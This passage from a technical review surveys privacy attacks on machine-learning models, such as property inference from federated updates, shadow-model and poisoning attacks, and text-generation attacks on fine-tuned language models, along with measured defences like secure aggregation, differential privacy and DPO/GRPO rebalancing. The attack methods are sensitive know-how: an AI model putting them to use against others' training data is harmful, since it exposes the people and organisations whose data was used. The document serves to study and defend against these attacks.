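Even after merging, a classifier could predict people's ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and their sex with an AUC of 0.65 from their scores on the released patterns. The main pattern concerned an immune response whose strength varied with ancestry in this group, so information about ancestry was part of the finding. Secure aggregation can't remove that information, however many hospitals join.

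This differs from inferring a property of one hospital's data. The adversary needs a person's gene-activity profile to compute the scores, and might predict ancestry or sex from the profile alone. Comparing the result with such a prediction would show how much the released patterns add. The result also doesn't reveal which hospital a person attended.

Adding parties can also give no protection when they hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank that knows customers' incomes and a shop that knows their purchases might train a joint model on both, which is called vertical federated learning. To make a prediction about a customer, a coordinator combines the parties' partial results into confidence scores, one for each possible answer, and sends them to the parties.

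Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, studied an adversary that reconstructs the other parties' data from the confidence scores, its own data and the joint model. They increased the number of parties from 5 to 25 in tests on images of handwritten digits. In the undefended runs of one attack, the average reconstruction error was 0.103 with 5 parties and 0.091 with 25. A lower error means a better reconstruction, so the extra parties gave no protection.

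Madabushi and colleagues explain that every party receives the same scores whatever the size of the federation. A second reason is that the extra parties add no new people. In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, each additional participant contributed gradients from other photos, which hid the target's. Here the parties divide the pixels of one image, so the scores depend on the same pixels whether five parties hold them or 25. The attack recovers individual features instead of properties. Madabushi and colleagues also caution that their finding on the number of parties still needs testing on other datasets.

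## Do the attacks work in federations of thousands, or on large models?

All the published accuracy curves for this attack end at 30 participants, which is many for a group of hospitals but very few for a system that trains on phones.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* introduced the usual names for two kinds of federation: cross-silo, in which each participant is an institution with its own data, and cross-device, in which each participant is a phone or another personal device. Cross-silo federations usually have fewer than a hundred institutions, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a range of two to hundreds for institutions and more than a million for devices, which tend to hold less data each. The best-known systems in daily use train on devices, according to *Research in Collaborative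 Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), a study based on interviews with people who work on cross-silo federations.

### Ten drug companies

MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together, is well inside the tested range of participant numbers. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predicted how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, using data on about 20 million compounds that the companies treat as trade secrets. All ten companies trained a shared part of the model, the trunk, and each added a private part for its own tests. In every round, each company computed a gradient for the trunk on one batch, and the server combined the gradients with secure aggregation. This is essentially synchronised SGD, the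 scheme in which Melis and colleagues measured the decline in attack accuracy on face images.

The companies also added a mask that only they could remove, so the server couldn't read even the aggregate. The main remaining threat was a curious fellow participant, the adversary Melis and colleagues studied.

In their risk analysis, Oldenhof and colleagues give the example of a company discovering that a competitor uses a certain compound, which could reveal the competitor's business strategy. They list property inference among the possible attacks but focus on membership inference, reasoning that if this basic attack fails, attacks that reveal more would probably fail too. Membership inference was over 90% accurate on a single company's update. Differential privacy made the models unacceptably inaccurate, so the project relied on secure aggregation and legal agreements.

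The reasoning about the basic attack is weak for property inference, because a characteristic shared by thousands of compounds can change a gradient far more than any one compound does. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, noise that greatly weakened membership inference barely affected property inference.

MELLODDY's inputs are also sparse, as text is, which could help an attacker. The model receives each compound as a fingerprint, a long list of chemical features, most of which are absent from any given molecule. A feature missing from the whole batch leaves zeros in the gradient of the trunk's first layer, as an unused word does in the embedding layer. If only one company works on molecules with a rare feature, the other nine add no noise to that part of the gradient.

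The companies sent only a random selection of gradient entries in each round, the same for everyone, so a curious partner would see any given entry only some of the time. But a training run typically made about 20 passes through the data, each in 50 or 80 batches, for a total of between 1,000 and 1,600 rounds. Companies with more data also had more weight in the aggregate, so the other companies' updates hid theirs less well. Oldenhof and colleagues don't test whether a partner could exploit any of this.

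Oldenhof and colleagues accept that a partner can learn from the aggregate that some company used a certain compound, but they want to keep the partner from learning which company. All ten companies therefore took part in every round, so that no company's arrival or absence could identify it. Because every company had to stay connected, the team removed the part of the secure aggregation protocol that handles lost connections. They also suggest legal agreements that let companies join or leave only in groups.

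### A keyboard with millions of users

A company cannot keep millions of phones connected, so Google trains the language models in its keyboard, Gboard, on phones that happen to be charging and on an unmetered network. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how many phones took part in training more than twenty of these models. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same cohort size, 6,500 phones, for an English keyboard model.

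| Federation | Participants | In each round | Rounds | Rounds any one participant joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | 10 | 10 | About 1,000 to 1,600 | All |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Portugal) | 830,000 | At least 6,500 | 530 | At most 8 |
| Gboard, English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | At least 6,500 | 1,360 | At most 2 |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | At least 6,500 | 3,600 | At most 3 |

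The cohort is a small part of the population but more than 200 times as large as the largest group in the face experiments. In the signal-and-noise model, a single round with 6,500 phones gives an AUC of 0.51, and averaging the eight rounds in which a phone might take part raises it only to 0.54. An adversary among ten companies can collect evidence about the same target more than a thousand times, but a phone takes part in only a few rounds. Many phones never take part. The US English model in the table needed about 8.8 million updates, but there were 15 million phones.

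An attacker with a single phone is also poorly placed, because the phone receives the model only in the few rounds it joins. For the Portuguese model in Portugal, at least 54 rounds passed before the same phone took part again, so the difference between the two versions it received combined at least 351,000 updates. An adversary with many phones could receive more versions of the model. If the server selected phones evenly, the adversary would need about 130 phones in Portugal and 2,550 in Brazil to have an average of one phone in each round.

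Attribution from the aggregates is out of reach, since 3,600 rounds supply only 3,600 equations for 16.6 million unknowns.

Rare words are also harder to spot among thousands of phones. If each participant has a 0.1% chance of using a word in a round, someone who uses it is nearly always the only one among 30 participants, but has only a 0.15% chance of being the only one among 6,500. A word that only one phone in 100,000 uses per round would still stand out 94% of the time when a phone did use it. However, Gboard's next-word models have vocabularies of only 10,000 to 20,000 words, which would include few words that rare.

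Longer local training hides what was in any single batch, but a phone's whole update is usually computed from one person's typing. Domingo-Ferrer worried about this case. A property of the whole dataset, such as the user's profession, could affect every batch and so remain in the update.

None of these obstacles applies to a server that reads updates one at a time. By 2023, Google had trained only two of the keyboard models with secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For the others, the cohort of 6,500 hid a phone's update from other phones but not from Google's server. The system lets the server use each update briefly without storing it, so users had to trust Google not to keep the updates. Google adds noise to limit what the trained model reveals about any one phone, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that this was by then required for all new language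 models in the keyboard's production features.

### The trial with 51,548 participants

So far, the argument that large federations are safe from attacks by other participants is based on calculation. Melis and colleagues acknowledged that some applications have thousands or millions of users, but didn't test the attack at that scale.

Naseri and colleagues report the only larger trial in a footnote. They treated 51,548 Reddit users as participants, each with 350 to 500 posts, and trained a 10-million-parameter model to predict the next word. They tried membership inference and property inference, and neither worked. But the models did not converge, and the footnote gives no figures for the attacks.

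Models can learn this task. In the same paper, Naseri and colleagues used this dataset to study participants who sabotage the model, and their word predictor reached about 19% accuracy in those experiments. The live keyboard models in the 2024 paper reached about 17%, although on different text. The failure to converge therefore probably came from the set-up of the privacy tests.

It's also unclear how many other updates were combined with the target's. In the sabotage experiments, the server selected about 10 or 100 participants per round for 300 rounds. If the privacy tests used the same numbers, the target's update was mixed with at most 99 others, far fewer than the total of 51,548 suggests. A target chosen at random would also have had only a 6% chance of ever taking part with 10 participants per round, and a 44% chance with 100, so the attack may have failed because the target's data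 was never used. The trial is therefore weak evidence that large federations are safe, and the calculations for Gboard are better evidence.

### Language models trained by several organisations

Even a small federation can work with a very large model. Hospitals or law firms that want a language model for their own field usually fine-tune an existing one, continuing its training on their own documents. Several of them can do this together through federated learning, often using adapters such as LoRA, which freeze the original parameters and train a much smaller set of new ones.

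Much of the privacy research on large language models is about recognising or recovering particular texts. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) covers both, and cites an evaluation of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in which membership inference was mostly only slightly better than guessing. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) argues that it cannot, and finds that existing defences reduce the leakage but also make the models worse. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studies property inference, but on models fine-tuned by a single party.

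No published study seems to have run the attack by Melis and colleagues on a federated language model with different numbers of participants. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) comes closest. It tests a method for catching participants who break a licence, in federations of 10 to 100 participants. The owner of a collection of documents hides a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text and later tries to find out which participants trained on it. This amounts to inferring a property of each participant's dataset.

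FedAttr works around secure aggregation by letting the server request sums of updates over chosen subsets of participants. To examine one participant, the server requests five sums that each cover that participant and five others, and five sums that each cover five participants but not that one. It averages each set and subtracts the second average from the first. The other participants' updates cancel on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of the examined participant's update. A detector measures how much this update strengthens the watermark in the current model, and the owner combines the results from all rounds.

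In the main experiment, ten participants fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, for five rounds. FedAttr correctly identified the three who had watermarked text and flagged no one else. With 100 participants, the average score of those with watermarked text fell from 10.12 to 7.83, still far above the threshold of 4, and the method made no mistakes.

This doesn't mean that property inference by a fellow participant would still work among 100 organisations. The noise in FedAttr's estimate depends mostly on the size of the subsets. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, going from 10 to 100 participants slightly less than doubles the variance of the noise if the subsets stay at five. But a fellow participant can't request subsets and gets only one sum per round, over all participants. Watermarks are also designed to be detectable, unlike ordinary properties.

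The method did worse when participants' data differed a lot, as real organisations' data often do. In one such test, it missed a third of the participants with watermarked text, but it did not wrongly flag any others.

Researchers are starting to design reconstruction attacks that a fellow participant could carry out. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) explains that, to an attacker, updates from many participants look like one update from a much larger batch. Earlier methods for recovering text fail once the batch contains more tokens (words or pieces of words) than a limit that depends on the width of the model's layers. Under model averaging, even a modest number of participants exceeds this limit. The paper presents an attack designed to work beyond it, in which a curious participant recovers other participants' text from the aggregate. An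 attacker who can read the text can also see many of its properties without training a detector for each.

If ten organisations fine-tune a language model together, a curious member can subtract its own update from the total to get the sum of the other nine, however many parameters the model has. In the face experiments by Naseri and colleagues, the attack still had an AUC of 0.87 with ten participants. That figure may not hold for language models, but the attack should still be near its most accurate with ten organisations, unlike in federations of thousands of phones.

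*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adapters narrow what the attacker sees. They usually leave the embedding layer frozen, so the aggregate no longer contains a list of the words that participants used. But the remaining updates are still large. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for a layer with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns has 96,000 parameters, compared with 9 million in the layer itself. Adapters for 50 such layers have 4.8 million parameters in total, whereas the face classifiers that Melis and colleagues attacked had roughly a million.

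Fine-tuning may also take only a few rounds, which gives the adversary fewer observations and can make an attack much weaker. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites a membership inference attack with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 non-members. The attack identified 0.18% of the true members from a single snapshot, but 25.3% when the adversary combined one participant's updates from many rounds. That adversary saw the participant's own updates, so combining aggregates from many rounds could help less.

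Collusion, which strips away the updates that hide the target, is a more realistic danger among ten organisations than among thousands of phones.

The small number of participants also matters when several organisations pretrain a language model from scratch at a few distant sites. If each site belongs to a different data owner, each owner's update is hidden only among the other owners' updates, even if every site has thousands of processors. If one company owns all the sites, there is no other participant to hide the data from.

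## Do the attacks carry over to centrally trained models?

Most models are trained centrally, meaning one organisation gathers the data, trains the model on its own machines and releases the result. An outsider never receives aggregated updates, so the attack by Melis and colleagues can't run as designed.

The outsider sees either the finished parameters (white-box access) or only the model's answers to queries (black-box access). According to De Cristofaro, some cloud services let clients download a model, but most sell predictions, each with a label and a confidence score.

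An adversary who sees only the finished model has much less information. In the two-party experiments, the adversary could score each batch of 32 photos in turn. A finished model is a single observation that combines all the batches, so even a perfect detector couldn't determine from it when a stranger's face first appeared.

### The closest cases

An employee who can record gradients during central training could use the update-based detector, and no other participants' updates would be mixed in. But that employee can usually open the training data too. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that anyone with access to the data can look up its properties directly. The attack would matter only for someone who can access the gradients but not the data, such as an outside contractor who handles stored gradients.

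Outsiders get something like an update when a company publishes one version of a model and later another. If both sets of parameters are public and the company used plain SGD, the difference between them is the sum of all T steps in between:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}-\theta_{\mathrm{old}} = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L(b_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its own records and publishes the result. The difference between the two models' weights comes from the hospital's data alone, much like an update under model averaging with two participants. But the adversary gets one such update instead of hundreds. To learn how a property changes the update, the adversary would have to use their own data to repeat the whole fine-tuning many times, with and without the property.

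Published work on model versions mostly compares their outputs rather than their parameters. In *Updates-Leak* (2019), the adversary gives a model the same inputs before and after an update, then uses a neural network to estimate what the new data contained from the change in outputs. When the update adds several records, one of the attacks estimates the proportions of their labels, which is close to inferring a property of the update.

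*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) studies a "snapshot attacker", who queries two versions of a language model to recover text from the data added between them. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) studies changed records instead of added ones. In tests with small models on two tabular datasets, shifts in the confidence scores could reveal which records had changed and how, and access to both versions could leak more than access to the newer one alone. These attacks recover labels, text or altered entries, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an attacker could infer a property such as whose photos a company has added.

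### Training models for comparison

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) described how to infer a property from a finished model five years before the attack on updates. The adversary assembles many datasets, half with the property and half without, and trains a comparison model on each, in the same way as the owner trained the target model. Most papers call these shadow models. The adversary then describes each one as a list of numbers, such as its parameters, trains a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart, and applies it to the target model. Berthold's attack on census records used this method with thousands of comparison models.

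An example for the update-based detector costs one gradient computation, but here each example costs an entire training run.

Ateniese and colleagues were more interested in trade secrets than privacy. They inferred the accents of the speakers whose recordings were used to train a speech recogniser, and whether a network-traffic classifier's training data included a certain type of traffic. To make the differences clear, they trained the models on strongly biased data. They admit that such models would probably perform too badly for anyone to sell, so their experiments show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how well it would work on ordinary products.

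Neural networks pose an extra difficulty because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. A layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and each gives a different list of parameters for the same model. Ganju and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by describing each layer in a way that doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. Suri and Evans later extended the method to the convolutional layers of image models.

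### Pooled data behind a query interface

Several parties can also train a central model together. In *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020), two parties use secure multi-party computation, a kind of cryptography that lets them train on their joint data without showing it to each other. They see no gradients and can only query the finished model.

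The adversary wants to know whether a third or two-thirds of the other party's records have some property. It trains 100 comparison models, each on its own data plus a simulated dataset for the other party. One prediction reveals almost nothing about a whole dataset, so the adversary sends up to 1,000 queries and gives all the probabilities to the meta-classifier together. Sending 1,000 queries costs between $1 and $10 at the prices De Cristofaro quoted for image classification in 2020.

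| What the joint model predicts | Property of the other party's data | Accuracy | Accuracy if the parties remove the property from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Education level | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Whether a patient stays in hospital | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
| Whether a patient stays in hospital | Gender | 61% | 59% |
| A community's crime rate | Income | 78% | 60% |
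| A community's crime rate | Divorce rate | 61% | 59% |
| Whether a product's reviews are positive | Product type | 86% | 72% |
| Whether a doctor's review is positive | Doctor's specialty | – | 74% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Removing the sensitive column often made little difference, because other columns contain much of the same information. In the census data, for example, gender is closely associated with marital status and occupation.

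The last row can be roughly compared with the attack on updates. Melis and colleagues also inferred doctors' specialties from Yelp reviews, with an almost perfect AUC. The 74% here is an accuracy, and the task is somewhat different, but a lower figure is what one would expect when the adversary can no longer get word lists from the embedding gradients.

How closely a property relates to the model's task seems to matter more here than it did for updates. Zhang and colleagues added an artificial property to two datasets to control its correlations. When the property was correlated with the label, the attack was at least 74% accurate. When it was correlated only with some of the other columns, accuracy was mostly close to 50%, although it rose to between 72% and 79% for logistic regression models with three input columns. On real data, however, the attack worked for properties nearly unrelated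 to the label, such as gender in the model of education levels.

The attack also worked better when the adversary contributed no data, because the adversary's records dilute the signal from the other party's records. With the artificial property correlated with the label, the attack was 89% to 100% accurate against neural networks, compared with 74% to 98% when the adversary supplied half the training data.

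Zhang and colleagues did not measure how accuracy changes with the number of parties. They say the signal weakens beyond two parties, but their reason is that it becomes harder to attribute a property to a particular party. Only one experiment includes a third party. In it, the adversary and one other party train a model together, then a newcomer joins and all three train a new one. The adversary compares the two models to infer whether men or women are the majority in the newcomer's data.

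When the newcomer had the same majority as the earlier party, the adversary was right 85% to 87% of the time, but simply assuming that newcomers resemble existing members would also have given the right answer. The case where a newcomer with a 30:70 split joined a party with a 70:30 split is a more demanding test of what the second version reveals. Accuracy there was 63%, only modestly better than guessing.

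### When the adversary supplies some of the data

A party that contributes data can also choose that data to make the model leak more. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021), the adversary submits records with false labels, chosen so that the model's later answers depend on how common the property is.

Suppose the model predicts income and the adversary wants to know how many women are in the data. It submits 100 records of women with a certain background, all labelled "high income". If the other parties have 50 similar records, 40 of them with low incomes, high-income labels outnumber low-income ones by 110 to 40, and the model predicts a high income for such women. If the others have 300, 240 of them with low incomes, low-income labels outnumber high-income ones by 240 to 160, and the model predicts a low income. The adversary can tell the two cases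 apart from the model's predictions for a few such women, without confidence scores.

Chase and colleagues used the attack on a model that predicts income to infer the shares of women and of racial groups in its training data. They also used it on a spam filter trained on company emails to infer the share of emails with a negative tone. With about 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack was more than 90% accurate in every experiment, including some where the adversary had to distinguish a share of 5% from one of 10%.

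They also added a random column unrelated to the rest of the data. On this property, the parameter-based attack by Ganju and colleagues was barely better than guessing, while poisoning made the inference nearly perfect. Poisoning has much the same effect as the active attack by Melis and colleagues. Cryptography doesn't prevent either attack, since it hides the parties' inputs but doesn't check that they are true.

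The number of parties matters here because it affects the adversary's share of the data. If ten parties contribute equally, the adversary supplies 10% of the pool, which was enough in these experiments. With 100 parties it supplies only 1%, so it would need accomplices or a much larger dataset than the others to poison as much.

### How much a finished model reveals

An accuracy of 90% means little without knowing how different the two possibilities were. Suri and Evans criticise earlier studies for attacking toy-like models and for asking the adversary to separate very different datasets, often ones where everyone or nobody had the property. They propose converting accuracy into a number of leaked records: the smallest number that an adversary would have to draw directly from the training distribution to guess equally well. If the adversary distinguishes shares $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$ with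 accuracy ω, this number is

$$n_{\mathrm{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log \max\!\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1},\,\frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)}$$

Distinguishing 50% from 90% with 95% accuracy is worth about three records. With the same accuracy, distinguishing 50% from 51% is worth about 84.

In *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the adversary trains 50 comparison models for each possible share of training data with the property, then checks which group's predictions are closer to those of the target's model. The table compares this attack with the parameter-based attack by Ganju and colleagues. In each case, the adversary has to tell whether 50% or 20% of the training data has the property.

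| Model's task | Property | Accuracy from predictions (records leaked) | Accuracy from parameters (records leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | Women | 90% (2.1) | 79% (0.8) |
| Surgical procedure, from Texas hospital records | Women | 89% (2.0) | 50% (under 0.1) |
| Smiling, from photos | Women | 90% (2.1) | 58% (under 0.1) |
| Open mouth, from photos | Wavy hair | 57% (under 0.1) | 92% (2.6) |
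| Age group, from hand X-rays | Women | 99.9% (20.1) | 99.4% (7.9) |

Most of these models leaked about as much information as two records would, which is enough to tell 20% from 50% but not to give a competitor a precise figure. The X-ray models leaked far more, and Suri and colleagues couldn't explain such differences by the type of data alone.

The row for wavy hair supports Melis and colleagues' finding about unrelated properties. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth, so it barely affects the predictions, but the parameters still contained a clear trace of it. An adversary who can only query a model may therefore miss properties that an adversary with access to its parameters would find.

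On the Texas hospital records, three earlier attacks did no better than guessing whether 20% or 50% of the patients were women. Anyone who had tried only those attacks would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

The attack weakens when the adversary's comparison models differ from the target's model. When the census model was a small neural network, accuracy averaged 82.5% over a range of shares if the adversary used the same design, but 56.6% if it used linear models. On face photos, accuracy dropped from 85% to 71% when the adversary built its comparison models on a ready-made network and the target's owner had trained one from scratch. Privacy noise in training also appeared to weaken the attack, but when the adversary trained its comparison models with the same noise, accuracy on the census data rose from 69% to 86%, higher than without any noise.

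Other restrictions on the adversary reduced accuracy less. If the model returned only labels, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data, and five comparison models per share were enough to reach 73%. But the adversary always had data from the same source as the target's, as in the experiments by Melis and colleagues. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.

In most cases, Suri and colleagues could infer the property after a single pass through the training data, before the model had become good at its task. The risk fell once the model began to overfit. The leak also started early when Melis and colleagues attacked the model trained on student reviews.

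### Fine-tuned language models

An adversary can estimate how common a property is in a language model's training data by sampling text from the model and counting how often the property appears. Huang and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. In their generation attack, the adversary gives the model three prompts, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 continuations of each, and has another language model label them. The adversary then uses the share of female patients in these texts as the estimate for the training data. The attack needs no auxiliary data or comparison models.

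Their second attack uses both. The adversary fine-tunes 35 to 42 comparison models on data with 20% to 80% women, and measures how often each model uses certain words. A meta-classifier then learns to estimate the share of women from about 30 of the most informative words, such as "his", "her" and "ovaries".

Which attack works better depends on how the owner fine-tuned the model. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to produce the whole conversation, including what the patient says. In question-answering mode, it learns to produce only the doctor's reply. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters in each mode, on data with 30%, 50% or 70% women. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over the three shares of women.

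| Model | Chat completion: generation | Chat completion: word frequency | Question answering: generation | Question answering: word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

An adversary who always answered "50%" would have an average error of 13.3 points. In chat-completion mode, both attacks are far more accurate than this constant answer, and the simpler one is the more accurate of the two. In question-answering mode, the generation attack is less accurate than the constant answer for all three models, and the word-frequency attack is clearly more accurate than the constant answer for only two.

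The generation attack fails in question-answering mode because the patient's gender mostly shows in the patient's own words, which the model hasn't learned to imitate. The model's texts therefore still reflect what it learned before fine-tuning. When the true share of women was 30%, the error for Llama-1 was 36.5 points, which puts the estimate at about 66%. That is close to the 64% share of women among patients in the model's texts before fine-tuning.

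Diagnoses come up in both halves of a conversation, so the generation attack worked in both modes for some of them. The errors were between 0.6 and 3.9 percentage points for mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of the training data, and digestive disorders, which made up 12.7%. For childbirth, which made up 10.6%, the errors were between 4.6 and 8.0 points, so the attack missed much of the true share.

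These errors also need to be compared with the error from sampling Pythia before fine-tuning. For mental disorders, that baseline error was 1.84 points, and attacking the fine-tuned versions gave 1.82 and 1.88, so the attack revealed nothing about the fine-tuning data despite its small error. For digestive disorders, the attack cut the error from 9.6 points to between 1.8 and 3.7, which is a leak.

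In question-answering mode, the word-frequency attack depends on knowing which model the owner started from. When the adversary built its comparison models from Llama-3 but the target was built from Llama-1, the error rose from about 7 points to 20 for true shares of 30% and 70%. In chat-completion mode, the starting model made little difference.

### Changing what the model writes

These attacks rely on the text a model generates, so its owner can try to change that text after fine-tuning. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, did this with two methods that developers normally use to make models helpful and harmless. The owner picks a target share, such as 50% women, and trains the model until its texts match that share.

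With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the owner samples texts from the model and pairs those about women with those about men. If women are too rare, the training makes the text about women in each pair more likely than the text about men. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewards texts that move the share of texts about women towards the target, and remeasures that share at each step. Neither method requires the original training data.

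These are the results for Llama-1 on the medical conversations in chat-completion mode, again as average errors in percentage points. F1 measures the quality of the model's answers.

| Defence | Error of the generation attack | Error of the word-frequency attack | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Balancing the data before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
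| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both methods raised the generation attack's error to about the level of a constant guess or higher. Error above that level adds no protection, because the aim is for the adversary to get the same answer whatever the truth is. With either method, the share of women in the model's texts stayed within about 4 points of 50% on average. The word-frequency attack became less accurate but was still better than guessing.

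Balancing the data protected this model better than either method, without reducing quality. On a second dataset, of medical calculations, balancing lowered accuracy from 37% to 35%, while DPO and GRPO kept it at about 37%. But that dataset is a weak test of secrecy, because the true shares were 3%, 5% and 7%, and the generation attack on the undefended model had an error of 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for guessing. Balancing also requires the original data and a new round of fine-tuning, so it is of little use for a model already in service.

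The protection weakened when the adversary used prompts that the owner hadn't trained on. The generation attack's error was then 11.7 points against DPO and 7.6 against GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. On these prompts, use of the word "her" still tracked the true share of women almost as closely as before. An adversary who knew about the defence could also apply it to their own comparison models. Suri and colleagues' adversary overcame privacy noise in the same way.

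*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a related step for classifiers. Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model on data with the opposite mix, using a penalty developed to make models fairer.

### The target's share of the data

Attackers can search either the training updates or the finished model for traces of a property that the owner never meant to reveal.

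| | Attack on updates | Attack on a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary observes | An aggregate in every round | One model, or its answers |
| What it usually infers | Whether a batch or a participant's dataset has the property | What share of the training data has the property |
| Cost of one example for the detector | One gradient under synchronised SGD | One full training run, except in the generation attack |
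| What hides the target | Other updates in the same sum | Other data in the training set |
| What a longer wait adds | More rounds to average | Nothing, until a new version appears |

An attack on a finished model depends on the target's share of the training data, much as an attack on updates depends on the number of participants. Suppose K parties of equal size pool their records. If the share of women in the target's data rises from 33% to 67%, the share in the pool rises by 34/K percentage points, which is 17 points with two parties, 2.8 with 12 and 1.1 with 30.

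Nobody has measured how this affects accuracy, but the 83% that Zhang and colleagues got for gender in the census data allows a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the adversary's score follows the pool's share of women, plus normally distributed noise. If the noise comes from the randomness of training and stays the same as the pool grows, the separation d falls as 1/K, and accuracy drops to about 56% with 12 parties and 53% with 30. If the noise comes from which records are in the pool, it shrinks as the pool grows, so d falls only as 1/√K, much as it does for updates, and accuracy is about 65% with 12 parties and 60% with 30.

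Real parties rarely supply the same number of records. A hospital chain that supplies half the records would be about as exposed among 30 parties as with a single partner, as long as the adversary knows the share of women in everyone else's data. A clinic that supplies 1% of the records can change the pool's share of women by at most one percentage point.

Data from other parties dilute a property's share of the training set, but they may not hide a property that only one party's data has. Huang and colleagues mention research on "property existence" attacks against models that generate images, which test whether the training set included any pictures of, say, a particular brand of car. If only one contributor had such pictures, the answer would still be yes after others added their data, although the trace could be harder to find. Rare words in text updates remain detectable for a similar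 reason.

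## Which defences work with few participants, and which need many?

Ten hospitals training a model together can't recruit a thousand more to hide their updates from one another, so they need a defence that works with ten participants. Melis and colleagues tried three simple changes to training that any number of participants can make.

### Simple changes to training

In one test, two participants trained the classifier of student reviews but sent only a fraction of their gradient entries in each round, an idea from earlier work by Shokri and Shmatikov. Melis and colleagues report these AUCs:

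| Property | 10% of entries sent | 50% sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's region | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Author's gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Whether the review is truthful | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Withholding nine-tenths of the gradient therefore did little to stop the attack. A property probably changes many entries at once, so a small sample of them still reveals it. The drug companies in MELLODDY also sent only a selection of entries, and this result suggests that doing so gave them little protection against property inference.

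Another option is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step and is commonly used to reduce overfitting. In tests by Melis and colleagues, it strengthened the attack. When they raised the dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the attack's AUC for inferring the author's region rose from 0.94 to 0.99. They had thought dropout might weaken the attack by leaving fewer active neurons to produce gradients. They attribute the increase to the network learning more informative features when it can't rely on any one of them, and to participants' updates differing more from one another. The joint model's own AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 at the highest dropout probability, 0.9.

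The participants can also agree to use only common words, so that rare ones never reach the embedding layer. Melis and colleagues tested this against membership inference only:

| Data | Words or places kept | Precision of the attack | AUC of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews | 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Student reviews | 500 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Location check-ins | 30,000 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
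| Location check-ins | 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Location check-ins | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With 3,000 places in the check-in data, the joint model was hardly better than guessing, but 65% of the attack's positive predictions were still correct. A smaller vocabulary might work better against attacks that identify authors by their rare words, but this has not been tested.

### What differential privacy guarantees

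Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn, whatever method the observer uses. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set of outcomes S,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here M is the whole training procedure, including the random noise it adds, and an outcome is everything the observer sees. A small ε means the two datasets lead to nearly the same outcomes. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which Naseri and colleagues set to 0.00001.

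The definition also limits how often an adversary can tell D from D′. Leaving δ aside, the adversary can give each answer at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If A is the adversary's accuracy averaged over the two datasets, then $A \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-A)$, and so

$$A \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

| ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
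| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 4.7 | 99.1% |
| 8.1 | 99.97% |
| 10.7 | 99.998% |

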